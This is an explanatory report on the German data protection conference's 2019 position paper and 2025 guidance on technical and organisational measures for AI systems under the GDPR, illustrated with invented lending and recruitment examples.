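# The German data protection conference's guidance on technical and organisational measures for AI systems, 2019 and 2025

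## The conference, the Federal Commissioner and the method behind the guidance

The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), or data protection conference, is the joint body of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities. Its position paper of 6 November 2019 and the guidance document its members adopted on 16 June 2025 recommend technical and organisational measures for developing and operating artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These measures are practical safeguards for personal data, such as encryption, access rules, deletion schedules and written records of where training data came from. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them in proportion to risk. A separate guidance paper of May 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz*, is for organisations that want to use AI systems.

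The GDPR has applied directly in every EU member state since 25 May 2018. In Germany, each of the sixteen states (Länder) has its own supervisory authority to enforce it, and the federation has another. Two companies doing the same thing in Hamburg and Munich therefore answer to different authorities, which could interpret the same article differently. One of the conference's main tasks is to prevent such differences.

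### Members, votes and documents

Under the DSK's rules of procedure (*Geschäftsordnung*, 2023), its members are the Federal Commissioner, the state commissioners and the president of the Bavarian State Office for Data Protection Supervision. Unlike the other states, Bavaria has one authority for public bodies and another for private companies. The conference therefore has 18 members but 17 votes, one for each state and one for the federation. The chair normally changes every year. Dieter Kugelmann of Rhineland-Palatinate held it in 2019 and Meike Kamp of Berlin in 2025.

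The members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a simple majority of the votes cast decides, and abstentions do not count. Resolutions generally need at least 12 votes. The 2025 text was guidance, not a resolution, so a simple majority was enough. Members who disagree with a joint position can ask the conference to name them as dissenters in the published document.

The conference sorts its papers by purpose. A resolution (*Entschließung*) is a public statement on data protection policy. A decision (*Beschluss*) gives the members' interpretation of a legal rule, or an accompanying recommendation. Guidance (*Orientierungshilfe*) gives practical help to manufacturers, the public and above all controllers. Controllers are the bodies that decide why and how to process personal data and are responsible for that processing under the GDPR.

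Position papers do not appear in this scheme, and the conference uses the label loosely. In June 2025 it issued one on booking doctors' appointments online, which the DSK's press release *Datenschutzkonferenz mahnt beim Thema Innere Sicherheit und veröffentlicht Anwendungshilfen* (2025) counts among the conference's decisions. Even the AI guidance, the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2025), calls itself a position paper at one point.

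None of these papers binds a court or a company. Even the conference's members are hardly bound, since the rules of procedure say only that they "should" accept a majority decision. The *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), a one-page list of reform proposals on the website of Hesse's data protection authority, include a statutory basis for the conference and binding majority decisions, which implies that it had neither in August 2026. The federal cabinet has also taken up the subject, and the stated aim in the Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* is to make data protection law more uniform and ease the burden on companies.

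A company must follow an order from its own supervisory authority, for instance to delete data or restrict processing, though it can challenge the order in court. The same authorities vote on the guidance, so a developer can learn from it what an inspector is likely to look for. The guidance is not binding, but a developer who takes another approach must still be able to prove that the result complies with the GDPR.

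### The Federal Commissioner

The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) casts one of the 17 votes and has no authority over the state supervisors. The office dates from 1978. According to the BfDI's *Tasks and powers*, the federal government proposes a candidate, whom the Bundestag, the federal parliament, elects without debate for a five-year term, renewable once. The Commissioner advises parliament and government, handles complaints, carries out inspections and represents Germany on the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities coordinate.

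The Commissioner supervises federal public bodies and companies that provide postal or telecommunications services. The official entry on complaints, *Datenschutzbeschwerde bei der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, gives as examples customs, the federal police, the federal pension insurer, tax offices, job centres run jointly by the federal government and municipalities, and large health insurers such as Barmer and Techniker Krankenkasse. State authorities supervise most other private companies, and so most AI developers.

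Ulrich Kelber, a computer scientist who had started his career in AI research, was Federal Commissioner in 2019. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who took office in September 2024, was Commissioner in 2025. She left well before her five-year term ended, and Moritz Hennemann had been in office for a few days when he first set out his priorities on 6 October 2026, as Dachwitz reported in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (2026).

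On 24 September 2019, six weeks before the conference published its position paper, Kelber held a symposium on AI and data protection in Berlin, which more than 150 guests attended (BfDI, 2019). Kelber conceded that self-learning systems are often black boxes and hard to assess under data protection law, but rejected the idea that AI and data protection are incompatible. In the prepared text of the opening speech, *Eröffnung des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, Kelber (2019) also disputed the charge that regulators were creating an artificial shortage of data, and argued that their concern was a fair balance of interests.

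Iris Plöger of the Federation of German Industries disagreed. She called the GDPR an impediment to development. In particular, she said its basic principle, that processing personal data is forbidden unless a legal ground permits it, was untenable in the age of AI. Jürgen Bönninger, whose company analyses vehicle inspection data, gave a counterexample. The company's software detects defective shock absorbers with high accuracy and needs no personal data. Manufacturers often send personal data anyway, and his staff have to remove it first.

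### The GDPR rules that the guidance applies

Under the principles in Article 5, processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. It must serve a purpose that the controller has fixed in advance, and use no more personal data than necessary for that purpose. The data must be accurate and secure, and the controller may keep them in identifiable form only as long as necessary. The controller must also be able to prove that it complies with these principles, a duty known as accountability.

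Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Where the law permits them, the person can generally demand that a human step in, and can contest the outcome.

Article 25 requires the controller to plan safeguards while still choosing the means of processing ("data protection by design") and to make the initial settings allow only the processing that the purpose requires ("data protection by default").

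Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. Systems must withstand attacks and failures, staff must be able to restore data quickly after an incident, and the controller must regularly test whether the measures work. If processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, Article 35 also requires the controller to do an impact assessment before starting. In it, the controller describes the planned processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and decides how to deal with the risks.

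### The Standard Data Protection Model

The authorities use the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM) to translate legal duties into concrete measures, because an engineer cannot build "fairness" or "accountability" directly from the text of a statute. The members accepted a trial version in November 2016, with Bavaria abstaining, according to the title page of the DSK's *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016). Version 2.0 is dated 5 November 2019, the day before the AI position paper. The 2025 guidance refers to version 3.1, the DSK's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024).

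Before applying the SDM, a controller settles the purpose and legal basis of the processing, which the method does not examine. The SDM starts from 23 central requirements that the authorities have drawn from the GDPR, plus rules on consent and on carrying out supervisors' orders. It assigns nearly all of them to one or more of seven protection goals (*Gewährleistungsziele*). It lists typical measures for each goal, and a catalogue describes measures in more detail. The controller breaks the processing down into data, systems and processes, assesses the risk to the people concerned and chooses measures to match that risk. An inspector can later check whether the required measures are in place.

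The duty to avoid discrimination in profiling shows how the DSK gets from a legal requirement to practical measures. The duty comes from Article 22 and a recital of the GDPR, and the DSK places it under the goal of integrity. To meet it, the controller identifies factors that could lead to discrimination before the system goes live and monitors them afterwards. For AI, the DSK mentions cleaning the training data and validating the results.

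Availability, integrity and confidentiality come from information security, and the SDM borrows much of its procedure from the IT baseline protection scheme of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. But the SDM covers risks to the people whom the data describe, while a security officer's job is to protect the organisation and its data.

| Protection goal | Meaning | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
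| Data minimisation | The controller processes only the personal data that the purpose requires. | A hospital removes names and addresses before training a model to forecast bed demand. |
| Availability | Authorised people can reach the data, and systems can process them when needed. | A clinic keeps a backup of its diagnostic system for the day a server fails. |
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised people cannot see or use the data. | A stranger cannot get a chatbot to reveal a customer's address from its training data. |
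| Integrity | Data stay intact, complete and up to date, and systems work as specified. | A developer detects false records that an attacker has slipped into the training set. |
| Intervenability | The controller can step into processing at any time, for instance to correct, delete or stop. | A bank can switch off a credit-scoring model and hand the cases to its staff. |
| Transparency | The people concerned, operators and supervisors can see which data serve which purpose, and where they go. | A developer records the source and original purpose of every training set. |
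| Unlinkability | Nobody combines data or uses them for a purpose other than the one laid down. | A retailer keeps recordings of service calls out of a model that rates customers' creditworthiness. |

The DSK acknowledges in the 2025 guidance that the goals can conflict, and asks for a balance between them. An AI developer is likely to meet this problem first with data minimisation. Suppose a developer has 100,000 images for training and testing a skin cancer detector, 1,000 of them from patients with dark skin. If the developer minimises the data by keeping a random 2,000 images, only about 20 images of dark skin remain, which gives the model very little to learn from.

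Testing also becomes less reliable. If the detector gets two of those 20 images wrong, its true error rate for this group could be from about 1 to 32 percent. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, the range would be about 8 to 12 percent. The smaller collection exposes fewer people's data, but the developer can no longer tell whether the product works for all its patients.

Article 5 limits data to what the purpose requires, which may be more than the minimum needed to produce a working model. If the purpose is a diagnosis that is reliable for every patient, the developer has a good argument that the other 980 images are necessary, and must be ready to defend it to a supervisory authority.

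### The Hambach Declaration

The conference had set out the legal side of the subject seven months before the position paper. On 3 April 2019 it adopted the *Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019) at Hambach Castle in Rhineland-Palatinate, the site of a mass rally for freedom and national unity in 1832. The members chose the castle for that history, according to the DSK's press release, *Datenschützer beschließen Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019). In the opening of the English version, the DSK's *Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the members call AI "a substantial challenge for freedom and democracy".

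Their most telling example concerns recruitment. A company that had hired mostly men trained a system on its successful applications, hoping for decisions free of human prejudice. The system rated women much lower, even though the applicants' sex had been withheld from it.

The declaration contains seven requirements, which the members derived from existing law:

1. AI must not turn people into objects. A machine may not take decisions with serious effects alone, and those affected can demand human intervention.
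2. Controllers may use AI only for constitutionally legitimate purposes. Any new use of personal data, including training, must be compatible with the purpose for which someone collected them.
3. AI must be transparent, comprehensible and explainable. Explaining the result is not enough; the controller must also be able to show how the decision came about.
4. AI must avoid discrimination. Controllers have to assess the risk before use and keep watching for it in operation.
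5. Data minimisation applies to training data too, and fully anonymous data may turn out to suffice.
6. Someone must be responsible. The parties have to establish who the controller is and say so clearly, and the controller has to prevent outsiders from manipulating the system's results.
7. AI needs technical and organisational standards. Pseudonymisation is one possible measure, but a person does not become pseudonymous merely by seeming to vanish in a large mass of data.

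Under the sixth point, the conference expected that an AI system processing personal data would usually need an impact assessment. The 2025 guidance is more reserved and only restates the legal test, which is whether the processing is likely to result in a high risk.

In the seventh point, the DSK admitted that there were as yet no specific standards for using AI in line with data protection law, and no detailed requirements for technical and organisational measures. It regarded developing these as an important task for industry and science, and promised to take an active part. The DSK's resolution of 6 November 2019, *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019), presented its own position paper, which turned the legal framework from Hambach into recommended measures for each phase in the life of an AI system.

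## The position paper of November 2019

The conference adopted the position paper at its 98th meeting, in Trier on 6 and 7 November 2019. The members also dealt with health apps, messenger services in hospitals and Windows 10. Thuringia's data protection commissioner (TLfDI) considered the Windows paper especially important in practice, and the TLfDI's *DSK beschließt Prüfschema zu Windows 10!* (2019) covers the AI recommendations in part of one sentence.

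In the accompanying resolution, the DSK offered the paper to controllers as a framework for planning and running AI systems. It wanted to make clear that AI and data protection are not necessarily opposed, and to use the paper as a basis for talks with politicians, businesses, researchers and consumer associations.

Manufacturers have a smaller role, although many controllers buy their AI from them. The position paper requires these controllers to determine before use whether they may rely on the supplier's assurances or must test the product themselves (DSK, 2019). The specific workings of each component must be explainable, and the DSK expects this of manufacturers in particular.

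### Machine learning in six phases

The DSK used "AI" to mean machine learning. An "AI component" is a rule, derived from data by a computer, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system normally contains at least one. Programs that only follow hand-written rules therefore fall outside the definition.

The DSK illustrated the methods it had in mind with a table from a 2018 brochure by the Fraunhofer research organisation. The table includes linear regression, decision trees, clustering and neural networks. The paper's examples are also typical of the time: product and music recommendations, self-driving cars, and software that distinguishes people from objects. None of them is a system that generates text or images.

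The DSK divides the life of an AI system into six phases:

1. Design of the system and its AI components.
2. Refinement (*Veredelung*) of raw data into training data.
3. Training of the components.
4. Validation of the data and components.
5. Use of the system.
6. Feedback of results into the system, which may change itself as a result.

The recommended measures add to the data protection requirements for any IT system. The DSK justified the extra effort by arguing that AI systems usually create high risks for the people concerned.

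### Purpose, hypothesis and training data

The controller first describes the purpose of the system as narrowly as possible, preferably in a machine-readable policy. If such policies used standard definitions, software could detect and record any use outside that purpose. The DSK did not name a standard or provide a sample policy.

At the same stage, the controller defines which results count as correct, what the various parties expect of the system, and which behaviour is unwanted. It must also determine which kinds of discrimination the law forbids.

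The controller then writes down a hypothesis about how each category of data will affect the results. For example, a hypothetical lender predicting which applicants will repay a loan might expect that a higher income lowers the predicted risk and that an applicant's first name makes no difference. The lender checks these expectations during training and again in operation. If the first name does affect the predictions, the lender can compare them with its written hypothesis and see that something has gone wrong.

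This works well for a table with columns such as income and age, but it is harder to apply to photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning on which to base a hypothesis.

The DSK wants the controller to document who generated the raw data, for what purpose and on what legal basis, who turned them into training data, and which organisations received them. The DSK treats training as a separate purpose, so the GDPR's limits on reusing data for a new purpose apply.

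During refinement, developers put the data into a uniform format, fill gaps and correct errors, and document the method for each step. Where possible they use synthetic or anonymous data. They also reduce the data to a few well-understood dimensions and estimate in advance how much data they need for an acceptable error rate. The DSK warned that one-sided data minimisation can make the model worse.

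In this part, the DSK advised developers to use only "very highly correlating" data if possible and to prove the correlation, but it did not specify what the data should correlate with. An input that correlates strongly with the outcome can be useful, but inputs that correlate strongly with each other are often redundant, and including them all would work against data minimisation.

Correlation also helps explain how a recruitment system like the one in the Hambach Declaration can disadvantage women without being given the applicants' sex. According to the DSK, first name, weight, purchases or a combination of these can serve as a proxy for sex.

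### Training and validation

Developers divide their data into four sets. They use primary training data only to train the system, and verification data to measure error rates and work out corrections. They leave test data untouched until the system is about to go into operation, then use them to determine its official error rate. If the system continues to learn in live use, the data it learns from are secondary training data.

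Keeping test data separate matters because developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test data no longer know how well it will do on new cases. The DSK also described it as desirable for scientists to develop standard test sets for different fields, so that independent institutions could measure error rates, but it did not assign the task to anyone.

Some test data should deliberately contain errors or interference, to check whether the system still behaves acceptably when the input is poor. Developers should also watch for "catastrophic forgetting", where further training suddenly destroys an ability the component had.

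If nobody can explain which parts of a component produce its decisions, the DSK recommends black-box tests. The tester generates artificial inputs, varies them and observes how the output changes, without looking inside the model. The invented lender could submit 5,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the first name. If the decisions differ in 300 pairs, the name influences the result.

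The method works for any type of machine learning, but its findings are statistical. There may be far too many possible inputs to test them all. The controller therefore has to document how it examined inputs that differ strongly from the training data, and how the system reacted to disturbances.

Before relying on black-box tests alone, the developer should check whether a simpler model can approximate the complex one well enough to explain it. If none can, the developer should at least show that the system is stable and explain why people cannot interpret its intermediate results.

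The amount of explanation depends on who receives it. People affected mainly need to know that an AI system was involved and where to find out more. Controllers need an account of every step, and supervisory authorities also need to know, for instance, how certain the system's results are.

A trained component can also reveal more than its purpose requires. Software that distinguishes people from objects must not be able to identify individuals from its training data. Someone could use a music recommender's suggestions to train a second system that predicts political views. The DSK conceded that technology cannot always prevent such links. If a system still produces such results, the controller must make sure nobody processes them further.

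The DSK recommends familiar security methods against tampering, such as digital signatures on training data and on the learned parameters. It also recommends that the controller log every change to the system, including retraining.

### Use and feedback

When a final decision would lead to steps that pose a high risk to someone, a person has to approve or reject it first. Until then the system stays in a waiting state, which the DSK calls by the English word "pending". If the output could endanger someone's physical safety, the controller should also run the same inputs through an alternative system to see whether it gives the same answer.

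The log of a final decision records the approval or rejection, the time, the person responsible and, where appropriate, the reasons, and it has to be tamper-proof. The DSK did not specify what the person must check before approving, but an inspector can see from the log whether approvals came too quickly for proper examination, for example if an employee approved 200 refusals in ten minutes.

People affected by a decision must be able to find out how it came about. Where possible, the controller also tells them whether they narrowly missed a threshold. They need an easy way to contest the decision, and the controller can use successful challenges to improve the system.

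According to the DSK, computation should take place on the user's own device whenever possible, and otherwise on equipment under the controller's control. If data have to travel to an AI component elsewhere, the DSK requires end-to-end encryption. An ordinary server must decrypt the data before it can compute with them, so encryption alone does not keep them from the server's operator. The DSK adds that only authorised people may process the data there. For cloud services, the controller has to clarify what the provider can see. If the risk is too great, the controller must train and run the system on its own machines.

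While the system is in operation, the controller should discard output that the purpose does not require. If the system processes data that prove irrelevant, the controller should retrain it on a reduced data set. The controller should anonymise or pseudonymise results before using them for further training.

The system also needs functions that let people exercise their rights to access, correction, deletion and restriction. The DSK did not explain how to delete a person's data from a component that has already been trained on it.

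### The annex

The annex is a table in which the DSK assigns each measure to one phase and one of the seven protection goals. It has 69 rows, distributed as follows:

| Phase | Transparency | Integrity | Data minimisation | Unlinkability | Confidentiality | Intervenability | Availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Refinement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
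| Training | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Validation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Use | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Feedback | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 23 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 69 |

Transparency and integrity account for 48 of the 69 rows, about 70 percent. Many of the transparency rows concern documentation, often of a measure that has its own row under another goal. Preventing unauthorised changes to AI components appears twice, once for training and once for use. There are therefore fewer than 69 distinct measures.

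The annex is also less complete than the main text. Its table has only one row on availability, which covers raw and training data, although the DSK elsewhere requires controllers to be able to restore lost output and to compensate quickly for a system failure. The table has no row on deleting a person's data. A controller who uses only the table as a checklist will miss these points.

### Two rules for choosing a system

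The paper's most demanding passages concern the choice of technology. Under the first rule, a controller must choose a deterministic system over a non-deterministic one if the two are comparably efficient and effective. If the non-deterministic system performs better, the controller may use it after carefully weighing the risks, but must then quantify the advantage and state the possible risks and their probability.

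The second rule is that a controller choosing between otherwise equivalent components should take the one that is easier for people to understand. Anyone who wants to use a neural network where a regression model or decision tree might be enough has to justify that choice.

It is unclear which systems count as non-deterministic. Computer scientists usually call a program deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and a neural network that has stopped learning can meet that test. The DSK, however, defines deterministic as "completely predictable", and hardly anyone can predict what a large network will do without running it. A lender using such a network has to provide only a justification under the second rule if the usual definition applies, but it probably has to provide figures as well under the DSK's definition, and a careful lender would do so.

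Suppose the invented lender compares a decision tree with a neural network on 10,000 past loans. Of these borrowers, 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted. Among those who repaid, 1,000 had lived in Germany for less than five years.

| Errors on the invented test data | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters whom the model would accept | 400 | 360 |
| Reliable borrowers whom it would refuse | 900 | 810 |
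| All errors | 1,300 | 1,170 |
| Refusals among the 1,000 reliable recent arrivals | 110 (11%) | 160 (16%) |
| Refusals among the other 8,000 reliable borrowers | 790 (9.9%) | 650 (8.1%) |

The network is right in 88.3 percent of cases and the tree in 87 percent. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the lender looks at the cases where the models disagree. If there are 900 of these, and the network is right in 515 and the tree in 385, the network's likely advantage is about 70 to 190 fewer errors per 10,000 applications. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance.

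The lender also has to describe the risk. The network wrongly refuses fewer people overall, but for reliable applicants who are new to Germany, the probability of a wrongful refusal rises from 11 to 16 percent. Length of residence may be a proxy for ethnic origin. A lender that reported only the 1.3-point gain in accuracy would not have met the DSK's requirement, because that average does not show the higher risk for newcomers.

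As a third option, the lender could use the network to find patterns and build a better tree from them. The DSK expressly allows a controller to develop a deterministic system with the help of a non-deterministic one. If the new tree makes 1,200 errors, the network's lead shrinks to 30 errors. If the two models disagree on about as many cases as before, that difference could easily be chance. The models would then be equivalent for practical purposes, and the lender should choose the tree, provided that its results for recent arrivals are also acceptable.

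If the network still performs clearly better, the lender has to argue that the gain justifies the risk. The DSK gives no threshold for how large the gain must be for a given risk, and a supervisory authority may disagree with the lender.

### Reception up to 2024

Detailed public responses to the paper are scarce. In the BfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2020), the annual report for 2019, Kelber covered it in a short paragraph that largely repeats the resolution. In his recommendation on AI in the same report, he proposed writing a "principle of explainability" into law and following the seven requirements of the Hambach Declaration, but did not mention the position paper.

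Kelber's concern about black boxes also applies to impact assessments. In *Der Einzug der Künstlichen Intelligenz in die Rechtspflege*, the prepared text of a lecture in Saarbrücken seven weeks before the Trier meeting, Kelber (2019) argued that controllers often cannot carry out an adequate impact assessment for self-learning systems. The position paper nevertheless repeats the GDPR's requirement to carry one out.

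Black-box tests let a controller judge a system's risks from its behaviour, but the results apply only to the system as it was when tested. If the system goes on learning, they may soon be out of date, so the DSK also wants regular checks during operation.

Some legal scholars saw a deeper problem in the GDPR itself. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, AI may conflict with almost all of the regulation's principles for processing data, mainly because the GDPR's drafters did not sufficiently consider AI. If so, technical measures can ease the conflict but cannot remove it. For example, a controller may have no lawful way to use its training data even if it has documented exactly where they came from.

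Georg Borges, a law professor at Saarland University, took a middle position in *Potenziale von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit Blick auf das Datenschutzrecht* (2021). He hypothesised that data protection is one part of a legal framework that was still unfinished, rather than simply a foundation for AI or simply a brake on it. He noted that many people saw data protection as excessive bureaucracy and an obstacle to innovation. He also found that data protection law deals with some risks of AI very thoroughly and with others barely or not at all.

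These arguments concern data protection law in general, as does the criticism the Federation of German Industries made at Kelber's symposium, before the paper appeared. It is unclear how far companies, auditors or certification bodies used the DSK's recommendations.

In his March 2023 talk *Datenschutzrechtliche und sicherheitstechnische Vorgaben für KI-Systeme*, the lawyer Kloos (2023) turned much of the annex into a checklist arranged by phase. He kept the hypothesis, the separate data sets, the noisy test data and the human approval of high-risk decisions. The machine-readable policy and the information about narrowly missed thresholds do not appear on his slides.

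Kloos called local computation "federated learning", a term the DSK had not used. The two only partly overlap. In federated learning, devices train a shared model on their own data and send back the changes to the model, whereas the DSK also wanted the finished system to run on the user's device.

He combined the checklist with the EU's draft AI regulation and the Federal Office for Information Security's list of attacks. The DSK had dealt with manipulation in general terms, while the list separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. The latter include extraction attacks, in which an outsider recovers information about the training data from the model.

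## The guidance of June 2025, from design to operation

From 2023 on, many companies and authorities wanted to use large language models, which most people know as chatbots. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The EU also passed the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. It leaves the handling of personal data largely to the GDPR, so the two laws apply side by side, as Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's data protection commissioner (LfDI MV) explained in the *20. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2026).

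In 2025 the DSK also adopted the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Under this definition, an AI system runs on machines with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may, but need not, adapt after it goes into operation. The DSK now calls the trained part of a system an AI model instead of an AI component.

The DSK first addressed organisations that use AI. Its *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), dated 6 May, covers choosing, introducing and using AI applications, especially language models. It does not focus on training, because these organisations normally have no influence over how a model is trained. They must still make sure that a developer's mistakes in training do not affect their own processing. The DSK prefers closed systems, where the data stay in a sealed environment and the provider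 does not use them for training.

Two of the examples from 2024 concern hiring. In one, an AI application evaluates all job applicants and sends interview invitations itself, which violates Article 22 of the GDPR. The DSK requires a human decision-maker with real discretion, and does not accept staff shortages or time pressure as reasons for adopting results unchecked. In the other, which resembles the recruitment case in the Hambach Declaration, an application recommends preferring men. Following this advice would mean processing the applicants' sex unlawfully, because German equal treatment law forbids such a preference.

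### Adoption and scope

The conference's technology working group drafted the 2025 guidance. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which has chaired the group since 1993, presented the text to the members. A separate working group on AI first met on 23 January 2025, according to the DSK's March minutes (DSK, 2025). The draft was already well advanced by then, and the AI group agreed that the technology group should finish it.

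All members attended the online meeting of 16 June 2025. After a detailed discussion, they adopted the guidance with 13 votes in favour, none against and 4 abstentions. In its minutes, the DSK (2025) called this unanimous, which fits its rule that abstentions do not count. Most other items that day received all 17 votes, and none had as many abstentions. The minutes contain neither the names of those who abstained nor their reasons, so it is unknown how the Federal Commissioner voted. The AI working group now leads any further work on the text.

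The guidance is mainly for manufacturers and developers, though buyers can use it to see what they could ask of a supplier. It covers everything from specialised medical software to general-purpose systems. The DSK excluded only systems that certainly involve no personal data in training or use, such as those that forecast natural events.

The guidance also set aside two large subjects, the law on crawling and scraping (the automated copying of data from websites) and the use of somebody else's model in a new system, whether through further training or an online interface. Many companies build their products on other companies' models, so they will find much of the guidance useful but incomplete. Even so, the DSK banned certain kinds of scraping and told developers to check third-party models for hidden manipulation.

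According to the DSK, developers are usually the controllers during design and development. An organisation that puts the system to use is then the controller, but it can comply with the law only if the developer has made this possible.

An invented IT company serves as an example. It wants to train its own language model further to screen applications for its own jobs. The model reads a CV, recommends inviting or rejecting the applicant, and writes a short summary. The company receives 12,000 applications a year, employs 60 recruiters and has 60,000 old applications that, for this example, it may lawfully keep and reuse.

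### Design

The developer begins by recording the purpose, the legal basis and whether synthetic or anonymous data would be enough. The DSK recommends documenting the data with the method from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The developer records what the dataset contains, where it came from, whose data it includes, when and why it was collected, and which version is in use. Developers who collect data themselves should keep the script they used. All developers also document the experiments behind their choice of design.

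Anyone who trains on a public dataset needs a legal basis for the training and must make sure the dataset is not obviously unlawful. Warning signs include a missing source, a leak from the dark web, or a public ruling against the dataset's creators. The DSK would also be suspicious of a dataset that contains the exact home and work locations of thousands of people but states no legal basis.

Developers may not collect data from websites whose operators clearly object to its use for training, for example in a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. The IT company could not, for instance, add 30,000 profiles from a careers website with such a notice. The rule protects the people in the profiles only if the website's operator objects.

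The number of records also needs a justification. The DSK recommends starting with a small pilot study, adding data only if necessary and deleting what is no longer needed. The company compares its model's recommendations with the recruiters' past decisions:

| Applications used | Recommendations that differ from the recruiter's decision |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 19% |
| 20,000 | 17% |

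The first doubling added five percentage points and the second added two. A third would probably add about one, and would require processing 20,000 more people's data. The company stops at 20,000 applications and does not use the other 40,000.

If the law requires developers to tell people about the collection of their data, the developers must give them enough time to exercise their rights before training begins. The DSK did not say how long. The company writes to each batch of applicants and waits six weeks. In total, 400 people object and the company removes their applications, which leaves 19,600.

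The company then examines what the applications contain. The DSK prefers general to precise information, such as a year of birth instead of a full date, and wants developers to remove attributes that could lead to discrimination unless they are strictly necessary. It warns that a postcode can act as a proxy for a person's origin. Without postcodes, the company's model differs from the recruiters' decisions in 17.2 percent of cases instead of 17.0. That is 24 more cases a year, so the postcode is hardly necessary. This small increase may not make the model worse, because the recruiters may have favoured certain neighbourhoods.

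The DSK was stricter about such substitutes than it had been in 2019. If the law forbids using a piece of information, a developer may not infer it from harmless-looking data either, even as an intermediate step. The company's model therefore must not use a gap in a CV to estimate whether someone was seriously ill.

The DSK also recommends that developers compare a model's performance for different groups of people, but a company that may neither collect nor infer ethnic origin cannot easily do so. It could ask volunteers for explicit consent, although they may differ from other applicants.

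### Development

During development, the company prepares the data, then trains and tests the model. The company removes names and contact details, which the model does not need. In a system made of several parts, each part should receive only the data it needs for its task.

The DSK demands effective protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training data to change what the model learns. One measure is to compute a hash value, or digital fingerprint, for each record. If an employee later changes 150 rejections to invitations for applicants with a certificate from a friend's training school, those 150 records no longer match their original hash values.

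Hash values cannot reveal records that were false from the start, so the DSK also recommends checking the records statistically and examining their source. If 95 percent of applicants with that certificate received an invitation, compared with 20 percent of all applicants, the company should find out why.

Generative models can also repeat parts of their training data word for word. Developers must test whether this happens, either by accident or under attack. The company gives its model the first half of each of 1,000 CVs from the training set, and in seven cases the model reproduces the second half almost exactly. It does this for none of 1,000 CVs that were not in the training set. If the sample is typical, the model has memorised about 110 of the 15,680 CVs used for training. A detailed career history can identify someone even without a name.

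The DSK mentions as countermeasures differential privacy and techniques that help a model learn general patterns instead of single examples. With differential privacy, the developer adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can influence the model. More noise gives better protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

A system may also produce personal data while computing its result. The DSK's example is software that estimates where someone is looking. It may first calculate the exact position of the eyes, nose and mouth, which are biometric data. Developers must not store such intermediate results for long, and only a fixed group of people may have access to them.

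As in 2019, developers must keep test data separate. The company uses 15,680 applications for training, 1,960 to adjust the model and 1,960 for the final test. It splits them by person, because someone who applied twice could otherwise appear in both the training and the test data. In the final test, the model differs from the recruiters in 333 cases, or 17 percent. With a test set of this size, the true rate is probably between 15 and 19 percent.

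### Introduction

The third phase is the installation of the finished system. Whether the training data must be installed too depends on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour model keeps all its training examples. To assess a new application, it might find the five most similar old ones and recommend an invitation if at least three of those applicants received one. It cannot work without the old applications, so they have to be part of the installation.

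Training converts the examples given to a neural network into numerical parameters, and the network can then run without the originals. The DSK therefore says developers should not supply them. The parameters can still contain personal data, as the seven completed CVs show.

If the company had chosen a nearest-neighbour model and installed it on 60 recruiters' laptops, it would have distributed 60 copies of 15,680 applications, or 940,800 records. A central server would hold one copy and send each session only the data it needs. The DSK also suggests encryption when developers distribute models that contain personal data.

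The documentation should be understandable to non-developers. It should explain how the system works, how a person can intervene, and which settings are fixed and which the user can change.

### Operation

The DSK suggests several ways to help people examine a recommendation properly. As it did in 2019, it suggests that the system wait until someone has checked the result. It now adds that the system can impose a minimum time before anyone can confirm a recommendation, remind users that its results are imperfect, and show how uncertain each result is. The developer can also program the system to withhold results that are too uncertain.

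The company decides that the model will make no recommendation if it puts the probability of an invitation between 40 and 60 percent. This affects 150 of the 1,000 applications in a typical month, and in tests the model differed from the recruiters in 60 of 150 such cases. It differed from them in 13 percent of the other 850, compared with 17 percent of all applications. A minimum of two minutes for each of these 850 adds up to about 28 hours of work a month.

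None of this guarantees that a human makes the decision. In *Entscheidungsunterstützung im Lichte der KI-Verordnung*, a talk to data protection officers, Neiling (2026) applied a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice to such systems. The court had held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Neiling therefore advised checking how decisive the automated part is when job applicants are ranked. If the company's recruiters overturn only 7 of 700 recommended rejections, the model may in practice be making the decision, and Article 22 may apply.

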